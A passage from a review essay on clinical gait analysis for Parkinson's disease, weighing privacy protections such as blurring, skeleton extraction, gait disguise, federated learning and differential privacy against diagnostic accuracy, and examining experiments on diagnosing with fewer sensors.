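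Blurring can also damage the measurements. When Bajpai and Aravamuthan blurred faces before running joint-tracking software, the software's confidence fell for every joint, even the ankles. It also sometimes swapped left and right, which could mislead a doctor about Parkinson's disease, since it often affects one side more. A clinic should therefore extract the skeleton before blurring, but a laboratory that receives only the blurred copy can't do this. Retraining the tracker on blurred images may help. In *Effect of Face Blurring on Human Pose Estimation*, a tracker trained this way gave nearly the same joint angles as one trained on the originals, with a small difference at the elbow.

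Blurring a face can hide symptoms. Parkinson's disease, for example, often reduces facial movement, which *Interpretable Temporal Facial-Region Motion Analysis for In-the-Wild Parkinson's Disease Video Classification* (2026) uses to detect the disease in public videos. In *SafeTriage*, Cai, Ni and colleagues (2025) instead transfer stroke patients' facial movements to an artificial face. They report that the signs of stroke remain in the artificial video, so anyone who obtains it could still look for them.

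### Extracting skeletons on a phone

Sending only a skeleton hides much more than blurring does. Reddy, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying simulated gait impairments using privacy-preserving explainable artificial intelligence*, ran joint-tracking software on the phone, so only the positions of 33 body points per frame need to go to a server. Images of the face, clothes, room and bystanders can stay on the phone.

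Researchers filmed 27 able-bodied physical therapy students and teachers imitating seven ways of walking, one of them Parkinsonian. A classifier using skeletons from the video identified the correct walk 86.5% of the time with front and side views together, and 79.4% of the time with the side view alone. Healthy people acting out a shuffle may exaggerate it compared with patients who have early Parkinson's, so the model could do worse in a clinic. The 86.5% also doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using skeletons, which would take a comparison with a model given the full video.

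Part of the performance loss may come from using software light enough for a phone, such as MediaPipe, the tracker Reddy and colleagues used. When Bajpai and Aravamuthan put the same tracker into SecurePose, the share of its face detections that were correct fell from 99.2% to 76.9%. A skeleton also leaves out surroundings such as stairs. The phone could send the label "stairs" with the skeleton, which would reveal far less than a picture of them.

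Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) keep more of the context in *A Tri-Modal Vision–Language–Biomechanics Framework for BioGait-VLM Interpretable Clinical Gait Assessment*. Their model, BioGait-VLM, receives the video with faces blurred and, separately, the skeleton as a written list of joint angles. They tested it on public gait videos and new recordings of 30 patients with a compressed spinal cord in the neck. It sorted the videos into eight categories with 68.1% accuracy, and with 64.3% accuracy without the skeleton. Removing the skeleton made almost no difference on the Parkinson's category.

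The results don't include a version that used the skeleton alone, so a clinic can't tell from them whether it could do without the blurred video. Separating the skeleton data from the video would protect patients if different people held each one. A model that receives both still gets information about the patient's clothes, build and surroundings along with the movement.

### Disguising the walk

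People can be identified from a skeleton, as the virtual-reality experiment showed with only three points on the body. Replacing someone's whole appearance but keeping their pose leaves the same problem. In *Privacy Beyond the Face*, Weiß, Bonenberger and colleagues (2025) filmed ten people and used software to replace each with an artificial person in the same pose. Gait-recognition models could still largely distinguish them. With another such program, *StablePrivacy* (2026), rank-1 accuracy for gait matching fell from 24.7% to 13.0%. These programs keep the pose because the video would otherwise be useless for studying movement.

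Software has to change the movement itself to hide more of a person's identity. *GaitProtector* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that repeatedly adjusts a silhouette video until gait-recognition models rate it as less like the person and more like someone else. This reduced the average rank-1 accuracy of three recognition models from 87.2% to 20.0%.

Duan and colleagues also measured how the protection affected medical screening, which few such studies do. They altered videos from a different dataset and gave them to a model that screens for scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine. The model's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 74.2%, tripling its errors. A cruder method that reshapes the outline directly hid people better, reducing rank-1 accuracy to 5.0%, but the scoliosis model's accuracy was only 59.3%.

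GaitProtector is also slow. It takes about three minutes on a powerful processor to alter 30 frames, so altering the recording of Ines's two-minute test would take about six hours. It also imitates a real person's gait, so a recognition system may attribute Ines's walk to that person. Duan and colleagues recommend imitating artificial gaits or those of people who have consented.

### MIRAGE and attackers who retrain

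The recognition models in the GaitProtector test had learned from ordinary silhouettes. A determined attacker would train a model on altered ones instead. Carr, Che and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, test their protection against this kind of attacker. MIRAGE alters a skeleton sequence as the camera produces it:

1. Each frame contains the positions of 25 joints in three dimensions, or 75 numbers.
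2. A neural network takes in the current frame and all the earlier ones, and calculates a correction to each of the 75 numbers.
3. The program adds the corrections and releases the altered frame.

The formula is

released frame = original frame + β × correction,

where β is normally 1, and a lower value weakens the disguise. Because the network uses earlier frames, it can respond to how a person moves as well as to the pose of the moment.

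Carr and colleagues trained this network against other networks, some of which try to identify the person from the altered skeleton while others try to recognise the action. The correcting network scores better when identification fails and action recognition succeeds. It scores worse when it moves joints too far, changes their speed or alters the length of bones.

The imagined attacker has unaltered recordings of 40 people, labelled with their names, and a copy of MIRAGE, perhaps from a device that contains it. The attacker runs the recordings through MIRAGE, trains an identification model on the results, and uses it to identify people in altered recordings without names. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. The table gives results for one network design, retrained separately on each method's output to recognise people and actions.

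| Recording | Right person | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.4% | 89.1% |
| Moon and colleagues' earlier method, which corrects each frame by itself | 69.4% | 88.7% |
| MIRAGE | 43.4% | 83.9% |
| DisentangledTMR, which transfers the movement to another person's skeleton | 12.2% | 55.4% |

The strongest attacker, a different network trained for longer, identified the right person 49.3% of the time, down from 72.8% on unaltered recordings. Carr and colleagues therefore say that MIRAGE reduces identification but doesn't make people anonymous. The correction is consistent enough for a network to learn which identifying features remain.

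Attackers who don't retrain do much worse. The network design in the table, trained only on unaltered recordings, identified 10.4% of people. A developer who published only that figure would greatly overstate the protection. Even without retraining, one recognition model identified one person 43.9% of the time, although the median person's rate was below 3% for every model tested.

Legitimate users also have to retrain their models. An action-recognition model trained on unaltered skeletons was only 37.0% accurate on MIRAGE's output, so a clinic couldn't simply add MIRAGE to a diagnostic model it already owns. Lowering β to 0.3 raised accuracy to 77.7% in one test, but retrained attackers could then identify people 59.6% of the time.

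### Identity and diagnosis in the same movement

The 83.9% is for recognising everyday actions. It is unknown whether signs of disease survive the protection, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. An attacker can identify someone from a skeleton partly by their proportions, such as thigh length, and partly by how they move. Changing the proportions may do little harm to a diagnosis. But Ines's neurologist looks for her short steps, reduced arm swing and stiff turns, which also help an attacker identify her.

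Using an action-recognition network does little to make MIRAGE preserve these signs, because the correct label is "walking" whether Ines shuffles or strides across the kitchen. If the shuffle helps identify her, the correcting network scores better by removing it.

MIRAGE's corrections are also a concern because they moved joints by 21 centimetres on average, and moved the legs most. In Reddy and colleagues' side-view videos, the knees and ankles were the most useful points for telling gaits apart. If even a small part of the shift in joint positions changed the apparent step length, a severity score could be wrong.

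Developers could train MIRAGE to preserve a diagnosis instead of an action, but this would limit how well it could hide people, because a more detailed diagnosis fits fewer of them. Suppose 20 of the 40 people have Parkinson's disease. Even if the altered skeleton revealed only whether a person has it, an attacker looking for Ines would have 20 candidates instead of 40. If it also revealed which of four equally common grades of severity each patient had, an attacker looking for a patient would have only five.

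Someone could also still infer Ines's health from the recording, because the developer would have preserved the signs of disease on purpose. Carr and colleagues didn't test whether MIRAGE hides age, sex or health.

### Processing on the patient's device

A clinic can use on-device processing to avoid collecting recordings, rather than disguising them. The model runs on the patient's phone or on a computer attached to the camera, and only the result leaves the device.

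Running the model on the user's own device is already practical for motion sensors. Cai and Hong ran GaitFM on an iPhone, with readings from the phone, a smartwatch and an earphone. Each result took about 10 milliseconds with the phone alone and 23 with all three, and the devices' batteries drained about 6% faster. Accuracy need not fall if the phone runs the same model on the same data as a server would, but it may fall if developers have to shrink the model to fit a cheaper device.

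On-device processing greatly reduces the risk of leaks like Verkada's, because the supplier has no central store of recordings. The phone still holds the data until the software deletes it, so someone who steals or hacks the phone may get it. The result can also be sensitive, since an insurer would learn more from "probable Parkinson's disease" than from an hour of raw acceleration data. If the phone doesn't keep the recording, the neurologist can't check it when a result looks wrong.

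### Federated learning

A model on Ines's phone first has to learn from other people's recordings. *Federated learning* trains it without gathering those recordings in one place. A central server sends the same model to several clinics or phones. Each trains the model on its own data and returns the changed settings, which the server combines into a new model for the next round. If a clinic with 100 patients returns 0.40 for a setting and one with 300 patients returns 0.60, the average weighted by number of patients is 0.55.

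Researchers have begun using this for Parkinson's disease. In *Privacy and personalisation*, Hinchliffe, Hiden and colleagues (2026) use it to predict the disease's severity from everyday walking. *Wearable Sensor-Based IoT XAI Framework for Predicting Freezing of Gait* (2025) describes a version in which each patient's device trains a model on that patient's data.

The loss of accuracy from federated learning varies widely. In *Multi-Frequency Federated Learning for Human Activity Recognition Using Head-Worn Sensors* (2025), federated models recognised activities with 69.4% and 85.2% accuracy on two datasets, compared with 70.0% and 84.9% for models trained on pooled data. But in *Quantifying energy and accuracy trade-offs of federated learning on wearable health devices*, Rupaak, Khekare and colleagues (2026) measured a drop from 98.8% to 84.9% with a basic federated model. Training used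 35% less energy but took almost 70 times as long, because the server had to wait for slow devices.

A gait clinic can't assume it would get the better result. *Multimodal Intelligent Monitoring of Parkinson Disease*, a review, lists differences between patients and devices as a major obstacle, and those differences are large because the disease affects people unevenly. Training on each site's data alone isn't a good substitute. In *FedAvg for HAR* (2026), models trained on one participant's activities were 30% to 60% accurate on everyone's data, compared with 89% for a model trained on all of it.

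Federated learning also gives less privacy than its description suggests. *HIV-PrivFed*, which applies it to predicting HIV risk, points out that the changed settings can leak information about the training data. Secure aggregation lets the server see only the combined settings, not each clinic's, but the combined model can still leak information. Federated learning does not reduce how much anyone records, either. Each clinic must still protect its own patients' files, and some may have worse security than a single well-run data centre.

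### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits what a published result or trained model can reveal about any one person in the data. The developer adds enough random noise that the outcome would be almost as likely without that person. A number called ε (epsilon) sets how close the two must be:

probability of any outcome with Ines's data ≤ e^ε × probability of that outcome without her data.

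The same limit applies with the two cases swapped, though many systems allow a very small chance of exceeding it. When training a neural network, developers usually limit how far each example can change the model, then add noise to the combined change.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Ines's recording was in the training data. If the model was trained with differential privacy at an ε of 1, nothing in it could raise that chance above 73%. With ε at 5, the ceiling is 99.3%, which is hardly a limit. Real attacks may fall far short of the ceiling, but a patient can't judge the promise "we use differential privacy" without knowing the value of ε.

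She would also need to know whether ε applies to each stretch of walking or to each person. If ε is 0.1 per stretch and Ines contributed 100 stretches, the guarantee for Ines can be as weak as ε = 10.

Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues (2025), in *Aim High, Stay Private*, measured how much the noise reduces the usefulness of data from a study of about 600 students who wore a ring that tracks sleep and heart rate and answered surveys. They generated artificial records that imitate the real ones, adding different amounts of noise. A model predicting stress from the survey answers explained 71% of the variation in stress with the original data, 68% with ε at 5, and 39% with ε at 1, where the noise was greater.

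The ring data degraded more. In the original records, each hour of sleep below a student's own average was associated with a stress score 0.90 points higher. In the artificial records, the increase was only 0.32 points at ε = 5. At ε = 1 the relationship reversed, and students appeared slightly less stressed when they slept less. At ε = 10, an attack meant to detect whether someone was in the data did little better than guessing, but the researchers tried it on only eight records.

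These were tables of summary measurements, and raw gait signals contain far more detail to imitate. *Differential Privacy for Secure Machine Learning in Healthcare IoT-Cloud Systems* (2025) also reports that adding the noise directly to the data sharply reduces accuracy. One common type of classifier was 57.6% accurate with ε at 0.5 and 83.2% accurate with ε at 10.

How much accuracy a model loses to privacy noise depends on the task. *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, a review, cites a breast-cancer model that lost no accuracy at an ε of about 1.9, and other studies that lost 5% to 10% on complex or unbalanced data. Small groups can lose more, because noise that hides one person among thousands may also hide a pattern shared by only 30 people. This could affect patients who use walking frames, since gait datasets are often small.

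Differential privacy can protect Ines's data when it is used to train a model. It can't protect the data from her own test in the same way, because a diagnosis that would be almost as likely without her data would be useless to her. It also doesn't stop a model from learning that certain movements are associated with smoking. Someone could then use that association to infer from her movements that she smokes, even if her data was never used in training.

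### Hacking, health traits and the feeling of being watched

Each protection acts at a particular point, so it leaves different risks to Ines.

| Protection | Hacking at the source | Inferring health traits | Feeling watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring | Original video exposed until deletion | Posture and gait remain | Less embarrassment, but a camera is still there |
| Skeleton extraction | Original video exposed until deletion | Movement remains | As with blurring |
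| MIRAGE | Original skeleton and video exposed until deletion | Untested | Unchanged |
| On-device processing | Phone or camera holds the data | Outsiders get only the results | Somewhat less, if she trusts the device |
| Federated learning | Every site holds its own data | A finished model can still do it | Unchanged |
| Differential privacy | Her original recording is unprotected | A finished model can still do it | Unchanged |

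None of these methods protects the signal before the software processes it. Someone who controls the camera can watch the live video, however well the clinic disguises its stored files. Processing the video inside the camera and deleting each frame immediately would leave an intruder no archive to steal, which is a large improvement for a device that runs for months.

The feeling of being watched is harder to fix with software, because to a patient, a camera that sends only stick figures looks the same as one that sends everything. Showing Ines the stick figure that the clinic receives might reassure her, and a lens cover would let her check that the camera isn't filming her. Neither would help if, like Miss B, she mainly minded staff knowing how long she had been in the bathroom.

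Most of these protections would still be useful in a clinic that removed its camera. The leg sensor would keep recording how Ines walks, which can identify her, and her phone could analyse the recording without sending the raw signal anywhere.

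## Experiments on diagnosis with fewer sensors

If the clinic switches off the camera, Ines will want to know how many freezes the leg sensor misses by itself. The answer isn't obvious in advance, because a second sensor may detect something the first can't, repeat what the first already records, or give a model trained on a few dozen people more ways to make errors.

### The case for combining sensors

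Rao and colleagues argue that body sensors and cameras together describe gait more fully and capture subtler changes than either does alone. Each device has weaknesses that another can cover. Pressure floors are precise but bulky and expensive, and insoles are easier to use but less reliable. An ordinary camera gives only rough joint positions, so many researchers have used the Kinect, a Microsoft camera with a depth sensor. Its precision falls as the person walks away from it.

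Some experiments support combining several kinds of sensors. Wang, Beuving and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Detecting Freezing of Gait using Multi-modal Physiological Signals*, recorded brain, eye, heart and movement signals from 15 people with Parkinson's disease, who froze 551 times while turning in place. The team analyzed 248 of those freezes, and the measurements that changed with freezing included trembling in the lower body and the speed of the eye movements that steady gaze during a turn. A detector that used several kinds of signal performed better than detectors that used one. But brain and heart recordings could reveal conditions that have nothing to do with walking, so this gain in accuracy brings a privacy risk.

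*Explainable Parkinson's Disease Gait Recognition Using Multimodal RGB-D Fusion* (Alnaasan, Sarowar and Kim, 2025) combines colour video with depth images, which record how far away each point is, and reports higher accuracy than models with a single input. Both inputs come from one Kinect, so the patient faces the same device whether one or both are used. For privacy, the useful comparison is between depth alone and the two together, because a depth image shows a person's shape without the colours of their clothes or any printed text in view.

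An older study looks even better for combined sensing, although both of its inputs came from one set of foot sensors. *Multimodal Gait Recognition for Neurodegenerative Diseases* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that classifies walks as Parkinson's disease, Huntington's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis or healthy. Using the force under the foot and the timing of each stride, the model was right 99.3% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the best model with one input. Among other ways of combining the same two inputs, one reached 95.8% and two scored below 70%.

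In another test, Zhao and colleagues graded the severity of Parkinson's disease from foot force and acceleration. The combined model was 98.9% accurate, and the best single-input model was 97.5% accurate. But the force and acceleration recordings came from different patients in separate databases. Pairing one patient's footsteps with another's leg movements can't show what a second sensor adds for either patient. If the acceleration database had only a few people at each grade, the model might also have learned to recognise those people instead of their symptoms.

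### Using a leg sensor to train a video model

In cross-modal distillation, developers call the network trained on the extra sensor the *teacher* and the network that imitates it the *student*. They reward the student for matching the teacher as well as for getting the right answer. Singh and Biswas built ACESO, their freezing detector of September 2026, in this way:

1. They cut each São Paulo recording into windows of 7.8 seconds, starting one second apart. A window counts as freezing if it overlaps a freeze that the experts marked, and 31.4% of windows do.
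2. They trained one teacher on the leg sensor's readings and another on clinical text, then fixed both.
3. They trained the student on skeletons from the video.
4. They discarded the teachers and fitted a simple classifier to the 256 numbers with which the student summarises each window.

In the third step, the student's settings change so as to reduce this total:

J = label loss + Σ (λ × prediction loss + γ × feature loss),

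where Σ adds up the terms for the two teachers. The label loss is a penalty for being wrong about whether the patient froze. Freezing windows are rarer, so each counts for roughly twice as much as a non-freezing one. The weights λ and γ are 1 for the leg-sensor teacher and 0.5 for the text teacher.

The prediction loss compares the two networks' answers:

prediction loss = τ² × KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities).

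KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. Before the comparison, the program divides each network's raw scores by a "temperature" τ, here 4, which makes the probabilities less extreme. If the teacher scores a window 4 for freezing and 0 for not freezing, its probability of freezing is 98%, or 73% after softening. For a less certain window, scored 2 and 0, the probability drops from 88% to 62%. The student can therefore learn the teacher's confidence in each prediction, which a yes-or-no label doesn't include.

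The feature loss compares the numbers inside the networks:

feature loss = 1 − cos(h(student's vector), teacher's vector).

Here h is a small extra layer that converts the student's 256 numbers to the teacher's format, which has 128 numbers for the leg sensor. The loss is zero when the two vectors point the same way, because their cosine is then 1.

### Freezing with and without the camera

Singh and Biswas divided the 35 patients into five groups and tested models on each group after training them on the other four. They also tried the leg sensor and the text at inference, so their results show what each input contributes. ROC-AUC is in percent here, so 84% means 0.84.

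| What the model receives at inference | Balanced accuracy | ROC-AUC | Freezing windows caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, without distillation | 73.6% | 84.1% | 73.0% |
| Video, with distillation (ACESO) | 77.3% | 84.0% | 71.4% |
| Leg sensor | 74.2% | 89.6% | 78.8% |
| Leg sensor and undistilled video | 74.6% | 87.2% | 80.5% |
| Leg sensor, undistilled video and clinical text | 72.4% | 88.4% | 75.8% |
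| Clinical text | 49.4% | 49.3% | 53.6% |

Distillation raised the video model's balanced accuracy by 3.7 points. The distilled model correctly classified more of the non-freezing windows, 83.2% instead of 74.2%, but detected slightly fewer of the freezing ones. Singh and Biswas tried ten combinations of final classifier and method of producing the text, and distillation improved balanced accuracy in nine. ROC-AUC didn't change, so the distilled model was no better at ranking freezing windows above the others. Singh and Biswas say the gain is mainly in the operating point, the threshold at which the model raises an alarm.

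Ines's neurologist would count freezes rather than windows, and by that count distillation made detection worse. The undistilled model detected 145 of 173 freezes, while ACESO detected 127, or 18 fewer. ACESO also raised fewer false alarms, 1.67 a minute instead of 1.76, which comes to roughly 13 fewer over about 147 minutes of recordings. The share of non-freezing windows with a false alarm fell by about a third, far more than the number of separate alarms, so distillation seems mostly to have made the false alarms shorter. A clinic that wants to catch more than about 80% of freezing windows would do better with the undistilled model, which raises fewer false alarms at that level.

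The table seems to contradict itself about the leg sensor, which has the highest ROC-AUC but a lower balanced accuracy than ACESO. The threshold probably explains this too. Singh and Biswas chose each threshold on the training patients and applied it unchanged to the others, and a threshold that suits one group may suit another badly. If the scores of freezing and non-freezing windows follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible balanced accuracy is

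Φ(Φ⁻¹(ROC-AUC) / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This gives about 81% for the leg sensor and 76% for either video model. These are rough estimates (ACESO's actual 77.3% is slightly above its own), but they suggest that with a better threshold the leg sensor would come out ahead on both measures.

Adding undistilled video to the leg sensor lowered ROC-AUC from 89.6% to 87.2%, and no combination in the experiment matched the leg sensor alone. Extra information can reduce performance even though a model could in principle ignore it, because the model has to learn to ignore it. This one had 384 numbers per window and only about 28 patients to learn from.

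Based on these results, a clinic that wants to count freezes during a turning test has no diagnostic reason to film Ines. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one group of 35 people and video of only their legs, and the differences are reported without margins of error. A better method of combining the inputs might also make the camera useful. The results don't apply to a first diagnosis, where arm swing and posture may matter.

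### Removing the strap and keeping the camera

ACESO instead removes the strap, to save cost and trouble. The device it keeps can record Ines's home and her husband, and has an ROC-AUC 5.6 points lower than the strap's.

A developer who wanted to spare patients the camera could reverse the design, using video as the teacher and the leg sensor as the student. Singh and Biswas cite earlier work by Ni and colleagues that used skeletons to teach a smartwatch model to recognise actions. It is unclear whether this would help with freezing, since the leg sensor already outperforms video and may gain little from it.

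Even models that need "only video" can differ in how much of it they need. ACESO's student uses joint positions, so a clinic could delete each frame as soon as the software has found the joints. Biswas, Singh and Pal (2026), in *Freezing of Gait Prediction Under Spatial Occlusion*, describe a related design that gives up this advantage. When Ines turns, one leg hides the other and the software loses track of her joints. Their model then relies more on the picture itself:

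video features = α × skeleton features + (1 − α) × picture features.

The value of α lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the joint tracker's average confidence. The model learns this relationship during training, and α is meant to fall as confidence drops. This is a sensible way to handle unreliable tracking, but it requires the clinic to run the actual image through the model, including whatever is in the background.

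### The clinical text

ACESO's text teacher combines a patient profile, including age and disease severity scores, with a second-by-second description of the movement. The full teacher performed at chance, with a ROC-AUC of 49.3%. Adding it to undistilled video reduced ROC-AUC from 84.1% to 70.2%.

The profile is the likely cause. It stays the same whether or not the patient is freezing, so it can't be used to distinguish one moment from another, and it makes up 768 of the teacher's 815 numbers. The movement description alone had a ROC-AUC of 83.6%. To make the profile usable as a target, Singh and Biswas shifted the teacher's numbers one way for freezing windows and another way for the rest. But that shift comes from the same labels the student already learns from directly.

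The results don't include a student trained on the leg sensor's data alone, so we can't tell how much either teacher contributed. A developer applying the necessity test to the training patients would want to run that version before collecting anyone's clinical scores for this purpose. If it performed as well, collecting and storing the sensitive profile would have exposed patients to the risk of a leak with no benefit.

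The movement description uses only 47 words, for things like cadence, step size and direction of travel, and the model receives the share of seconds to which each word applies. With these 47 numbers, the model did almost as well as the undistilled skeleton network. Singh and Biswas also tried assigning the words by fixed rules, without a language model. This gave a ROC-AUC of 82.4% and a balanced accuracy of 74.9%, compared with 83.6% and 73.9% for the language model's version. A clinic could therefore produce the descriptions on its own computer without sending patients' measurements to an AI company. It could perhaps also keep the 47 numbers and delete the skeleton, although someone would first have to test how easily people could be identified from the numbers.

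### Training on random subsets

ACESO is built for one device. For an any-subset model, developers usually hide some of the sensors at random during training and change the model's settings so as to reduce

the average, over random subsets S, of loss(answer from the sensors in S, correct answer).

Without this step, a model can come to depend on a combination of signals that a patient who refuses one sensor will never supply.

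Cai and Hong used this method for GaitFM, published in November 2026. A single network turns the signal from each body location into a vector. The program puts the vectors into fixed slots, fills the empty slots with zeros, and adds a list of ones and zeros to mark which slots are in use. If the slots are for a phone, a watch and an earphone, and Ines has no earphone, the model receives

(phone vector, watch vector, zeros, 1, 1, 0).

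The last three numbers let the model distinguish a missing earphone from a still head. Cai and Hong also hid the gyroscope readings in half of the training examples, so the model can work from acceleration alone.

Researchers tested GaitFM on datasets with sensors at four, five or seven body locations, for tasks that included diagnosing Parkinson's disease, detecting freezing of gait and assessing stroke recovery. Using fewer locations generally reduced accuracy, but GaitFM outperformed older kinds of neural network across these combinations. It also diagnosed Parkinson's disease well from sensors on the wrists, thighs and head, which stood in for watches, phones and earphones.

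That would help patients who would rather use their own phones than visit a laboratory. But the experiment compares GaitFM with other kinds of network. To measure how much performance GaitFM loses by handling different sensor combinations, Cai and Hong would have to compare it with a copy trained for only one combination. And since every input is a motion sensor, the experiment can't show the effect of dropping a camera or a walkway.

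The test of everyday positions may also underestimate how much accuracy is lost when sensors are dropped. It used WearGait-PD, which, according to *A Comparative Review and Benchmarking Evaluation of Step Detection Methods*, contains 100 people with Parkinson's disease and 85 without. Cai and Hong set aside a fifth of participants for testing, or about 37 if they used everyone. In the same dataset, Sifat and colleagues could predict the diagnosis from the recording site alone. Cai and Hong kept each person on one side of the split, but this doesn't remove traces of the site. If every sensor carries such traces, a model can lose four of its five sensors and still score well by using the remaining one to identify the site. Cai and Hong do list hidden differences between datasets among their study's limitations.

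GaitFM also makes use of images without filming any patient. Cai and Hong started with a network already trained to fill in missing parts of about 1.28 million ordinary photographs. They then converted five-second stretches of motion data into image-like grids and trained the network to fill those in too. Across eight diagnostic datasets, starting from photographs raised ROC-AUC by 0.025 to 0.683. The largest gain is suspicious because ROC-AUC can't exceed 1, so the version without photographs must have scored 0.317 or less. That is much worse than guessing and suggests that its training had failed. The smaller gains are more believable. If they hold up, developers could sometimes use public images where they might otherwise have filmed volunteers.

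### Fewer readings from one sensor

A clinic can also keep a sensor and record less with it. Haresamudram, Mao and colleagues built VarMAE, a model that accepts recordings of different lengths and sampling rates (*Variable Input Masked Autoencoders for Wrist-Worn Accelerometry*, October 2026). They trained it on about 16,000 people's wrist data, mostly from the NHANES survey.

VarMAE divides a recording into pieces of 0.2 seconds. Each piece contains ten readings if the sensor takes 50 a second, or two if it takes ten a second, and a small network converts either into a vector of the same size. During training, the program takes 30 seconds of movement recorded at the full rate and cuts out a shorter clip, often at a lower rate. It hides three-quarters of the clip, and the model fills in the gaps, partly from the movement before and after the clip.

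The team tested the model on recognising gestures and everyday activities. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false and missed detections. These are averages over four collections:

| Readings per second | Data compared with the full rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 0.773 |
| 25 | 50% | 0.768 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.756 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.687 |

Discarding 80% of the readings lowered the score by less than two points. A developer who records 50 readings a second out of habit, when the task is to tell walking from sitting, would have trouble arguing that all of that data is necessary.

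The minimum sampling rate depends on the symptom, so the clinic can't use a result from activity recognition to set the rate for Ines's freezing test. A sensor that takes *r* readings a second can capture only movements slower than *r*/2 cycles a second. During freezing, the leg trembles at 3 to 8 cycles a second, so the clinic needs more than 16 readings a second to record the whole range. At ten readings a second, it would lose everything from five cycles a second up.

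Haresamudram and colleagues also found that hiding half of each short clip, instead of three-quarters, raised scores slightly at 50, 25 and 10 readings a second but lowered the score from 0.687 to 0.493 at five. A developer who tested only the higher rates would have chosen the version that did much worse at the lowest. The same could happen with missing sensors, so developers should test the reduced set they plan to offer before finalizing a model's settings.

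### Choosing sensors by their weights

Testing every combination of sensors takes a lot of work, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. In *A Dual-Use Framework for Clinical Gait Analysis*, Sadeghsalehi (2025) used a network to give each sensor a weight, hoping that a clinic could keep only the sensors with large weights. The recordings came from *A Dataset of Clinical Gait Signals with Wearable Sensors*, a public collection of 1,356 walks by 260 people from Voisard, Barrois and colleagues. Each person wore sensors on the head, the lower back and both feet while walking ten metres, turning and walking back.

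The network summarises each sensor's signal as a vector v and gives it a score e. The weight of sensor *i* is

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + exp(e₃) + exp(e₄)),

and the network classifies the person from the weighted sum of the four vectors. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, for example, would give weights of about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%.

The right foot got 52.5% of the weight for telling Parkinson's disease from healthy walking, followed by the head (32.9%), the left foot (11.2%) and the lower back (3.4%). Sadeghsalehi suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that a head sensor and a right-foot sensor might be enough, which would cut the number of sensors from four to two.

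The other tasks show why nobody should act on such weights alone. For hip arthritis, the right foot got 71.0% and the left foot 0.1%. For stroke, the figures were 77.4% and 0.0%. Both conditions often affect one side of the body, and a doctor would compare the two sides. Sadeghsalehi checked the data and found that all 15 patients with arthritis in one hip had it on the right, so the network did not need the left foot. A clinic that followed the weights would remove the left sensor and might then miss people with arthritis in the left hip.

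The explanation for stroke is less certain. Sadeghsalehi interprets a count of 47 right, 2 left and 0 ambidextrous as showing which side of the body the stroke affected. The word "ambidextrous" suggests that the count records handedness, and the count adds up to 49 in a group of 47 patients. Cai and Hong used the same collection to test GaitFM on hip arthritis and stroke, so removing the left-foot sensor could look harmless in their tests too.

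The test groups were also small, with 11 to 19 people per task. In the Parkinson's disease group, which had four patients and 11 healthy people, the network's balanced accuracy was 63.9%, and it detected only a third of the true cases. A clinic can't learn much about which sensors it needs from the weights of a network that misses most of the patients. The narrow margins of error around the weights reflect only the variation within those few people. Training the network again might produce quite different weights.

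Sadeghsalehi never ran the model with fewer sensors, which is the test a clinic would need. The weights alone don't show which sensors are necessary. A sensor with a small weight may still affect the sum if its vector contains large numbers, and another sensor might be able to replace one with a large weight. To find out whether a sensor is necessary, a developer has to remove it, retrain the model and test it on people who include the kinds of patient missing from the first group.

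### Doing without the pressure walkway

The evidence on dropping foot pressure sensors is weaker than the evidence on dropping the camera. Hizeh and colleagues cite one system that used pressure recordings alone to detect Parkinson's disease with 97.5% accuracy and grade its severity with 96.4%. In a study of 14 patients, pressure measurements reliably showed whether medication was working. The groups were small, however, and the 14-patient study included few people with advanced disease. These results show that a walkway or an insole can be useful as the only device, but not what a clinic would lose by removing it when a patient also wears a leg sensor.

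Neither of the two closest experiments shows whether fewer sensors are enough for diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues compared single and combined inputs, but they paired pressure data from some people with acceleration data from others. Lin and colleagues estimated the forces under the foot from two motion sensors, which suggests that motion and force measurements contain much of the same information. But they measured errors in the estimated force, and an estimate with a small average error could still miss detail that a diagnosis depends on. Testing this would require diagnosing the same patients from the measured forces and then from the estimated ones.

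Sensors in the building could replace both the walkway and the strap. Hizeh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dong and colleagues estimated 12 joint angles from floor vibrations as 20 participants walked, with an average error of 3.9 degrees. Hizeh and colleagues see this as a way to analyze gait at home while preserving privacy. It would spare Ines both the camera and the strap. But joint angles carry much of the same information as a skeleton, which can identify people, and the floor also vibrates when her husband or a visitor walks across it.

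### Privacy and accuracy in one experiment

The papers on ACESO, GaitFM, VarMAE and Sadeghsalehi's weights all measure accuracy, but none reports how well the remaining data identify a patient. Haresamudram and colleagues warn that detailed body measurements may expose sensitive information, but they don't test whether a lower sampling rate exposes less. The papers on GaitProtector and MIRAGE measure both identification and usefulness, but after altering the recordings rather than removing a sensor. Zhao and colleagues used one network design both to classify diseases and to identify 52 people from skeletons and silhouettes. The two tests had different participants and sensors, so they can't show how removing a device would affect both results.

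GaitFM already contains most of what is needed to test whether using fewer sensors makes patients harder to identify. Cai and Hong built a search tool that compares a patient's movement vector with those in a database and returns the three most similar cases, so that a doctor can look at their records. For people with Parkinson's disease, these cases had symptom scores closer to the patient's than randomly chosen ones did. But if the database holds an earlier recording of the same patient, the most similar case may well be that recording. Cai and Hong could measure how often the tool matches a patient to their own recording from a different day with each combination of sensors, and compare that identification rate with the diagnostic score.

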